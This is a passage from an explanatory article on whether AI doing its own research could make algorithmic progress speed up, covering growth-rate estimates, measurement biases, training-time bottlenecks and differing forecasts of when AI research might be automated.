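Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each improvement in the algorithms yields more than enough extra research to produce the next one, and slows if r is below 1. In the growth equation used earlier, r equals 1/(1 − φ), so progress speeds up if φ is above zero. This condition is much easier to meet than Kurzweil's, which requires φ to be exactly 1, because AI supplies the research labour, as in Ord's example. By the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, chips would meet the new condition, with an r of about 5, but the US economy as a whole would not, with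 an r of about 0.3.

For AI, the answer depends on how fast research inputs grow, which companies do not publish. If efficiency triples every year and research inputs double, r (the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates) is 1.6. If research inputs quadruple, r is 0.8. Inputs include staff as well as computing power for experiments, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes.

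Davidson also examines a bias in the numerator. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so growth in computing makes them look better than they would on a fixed stock of chips. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025, and its old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 amount to match the result. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 2.5. Using this smaller figure lowers r by about a quarter, which would matter only if r were close to 1. Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small if companies measure their progress every few months.

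Training time could also be a bottleneck, as well as chips, because large training runs take months and researchers have to wait for the results however quickly AI can write the code. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion from the public report.

### What forecasters make of it

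Informed people still draw very different conclusions from this evidence. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Pachocki's post also suggests that a similar surge of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

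The analogy partly holds. AI research resembles mathematics more than it resembles medicine or construction, because it is done largely on computers and many of its results can be scored. For example, software can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. But unlike a proof, a training method may work in a small test and fail in a large, very expensive run. Choosing which ideas to try in a large run takes the kind of judgment at which models were weakest in METR's latest tests.

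The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kwa's simple model, in METR's notes from February, gives a date in between, with AI automating 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

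These forecasts differ most on what happens after the current burst of progress. Patel expects the growth rate to rise again soon, as AI takes over more of the research. Under longer timelines, it could stay level or fall for several years as reinforcement learning uses up its easiest gains and budgets stop growing so quickly. Even Erdil's forecast allows for much faster change than a doubling of the growth rate every decade, which would raise the rate only about 2.6-fold by 2040.
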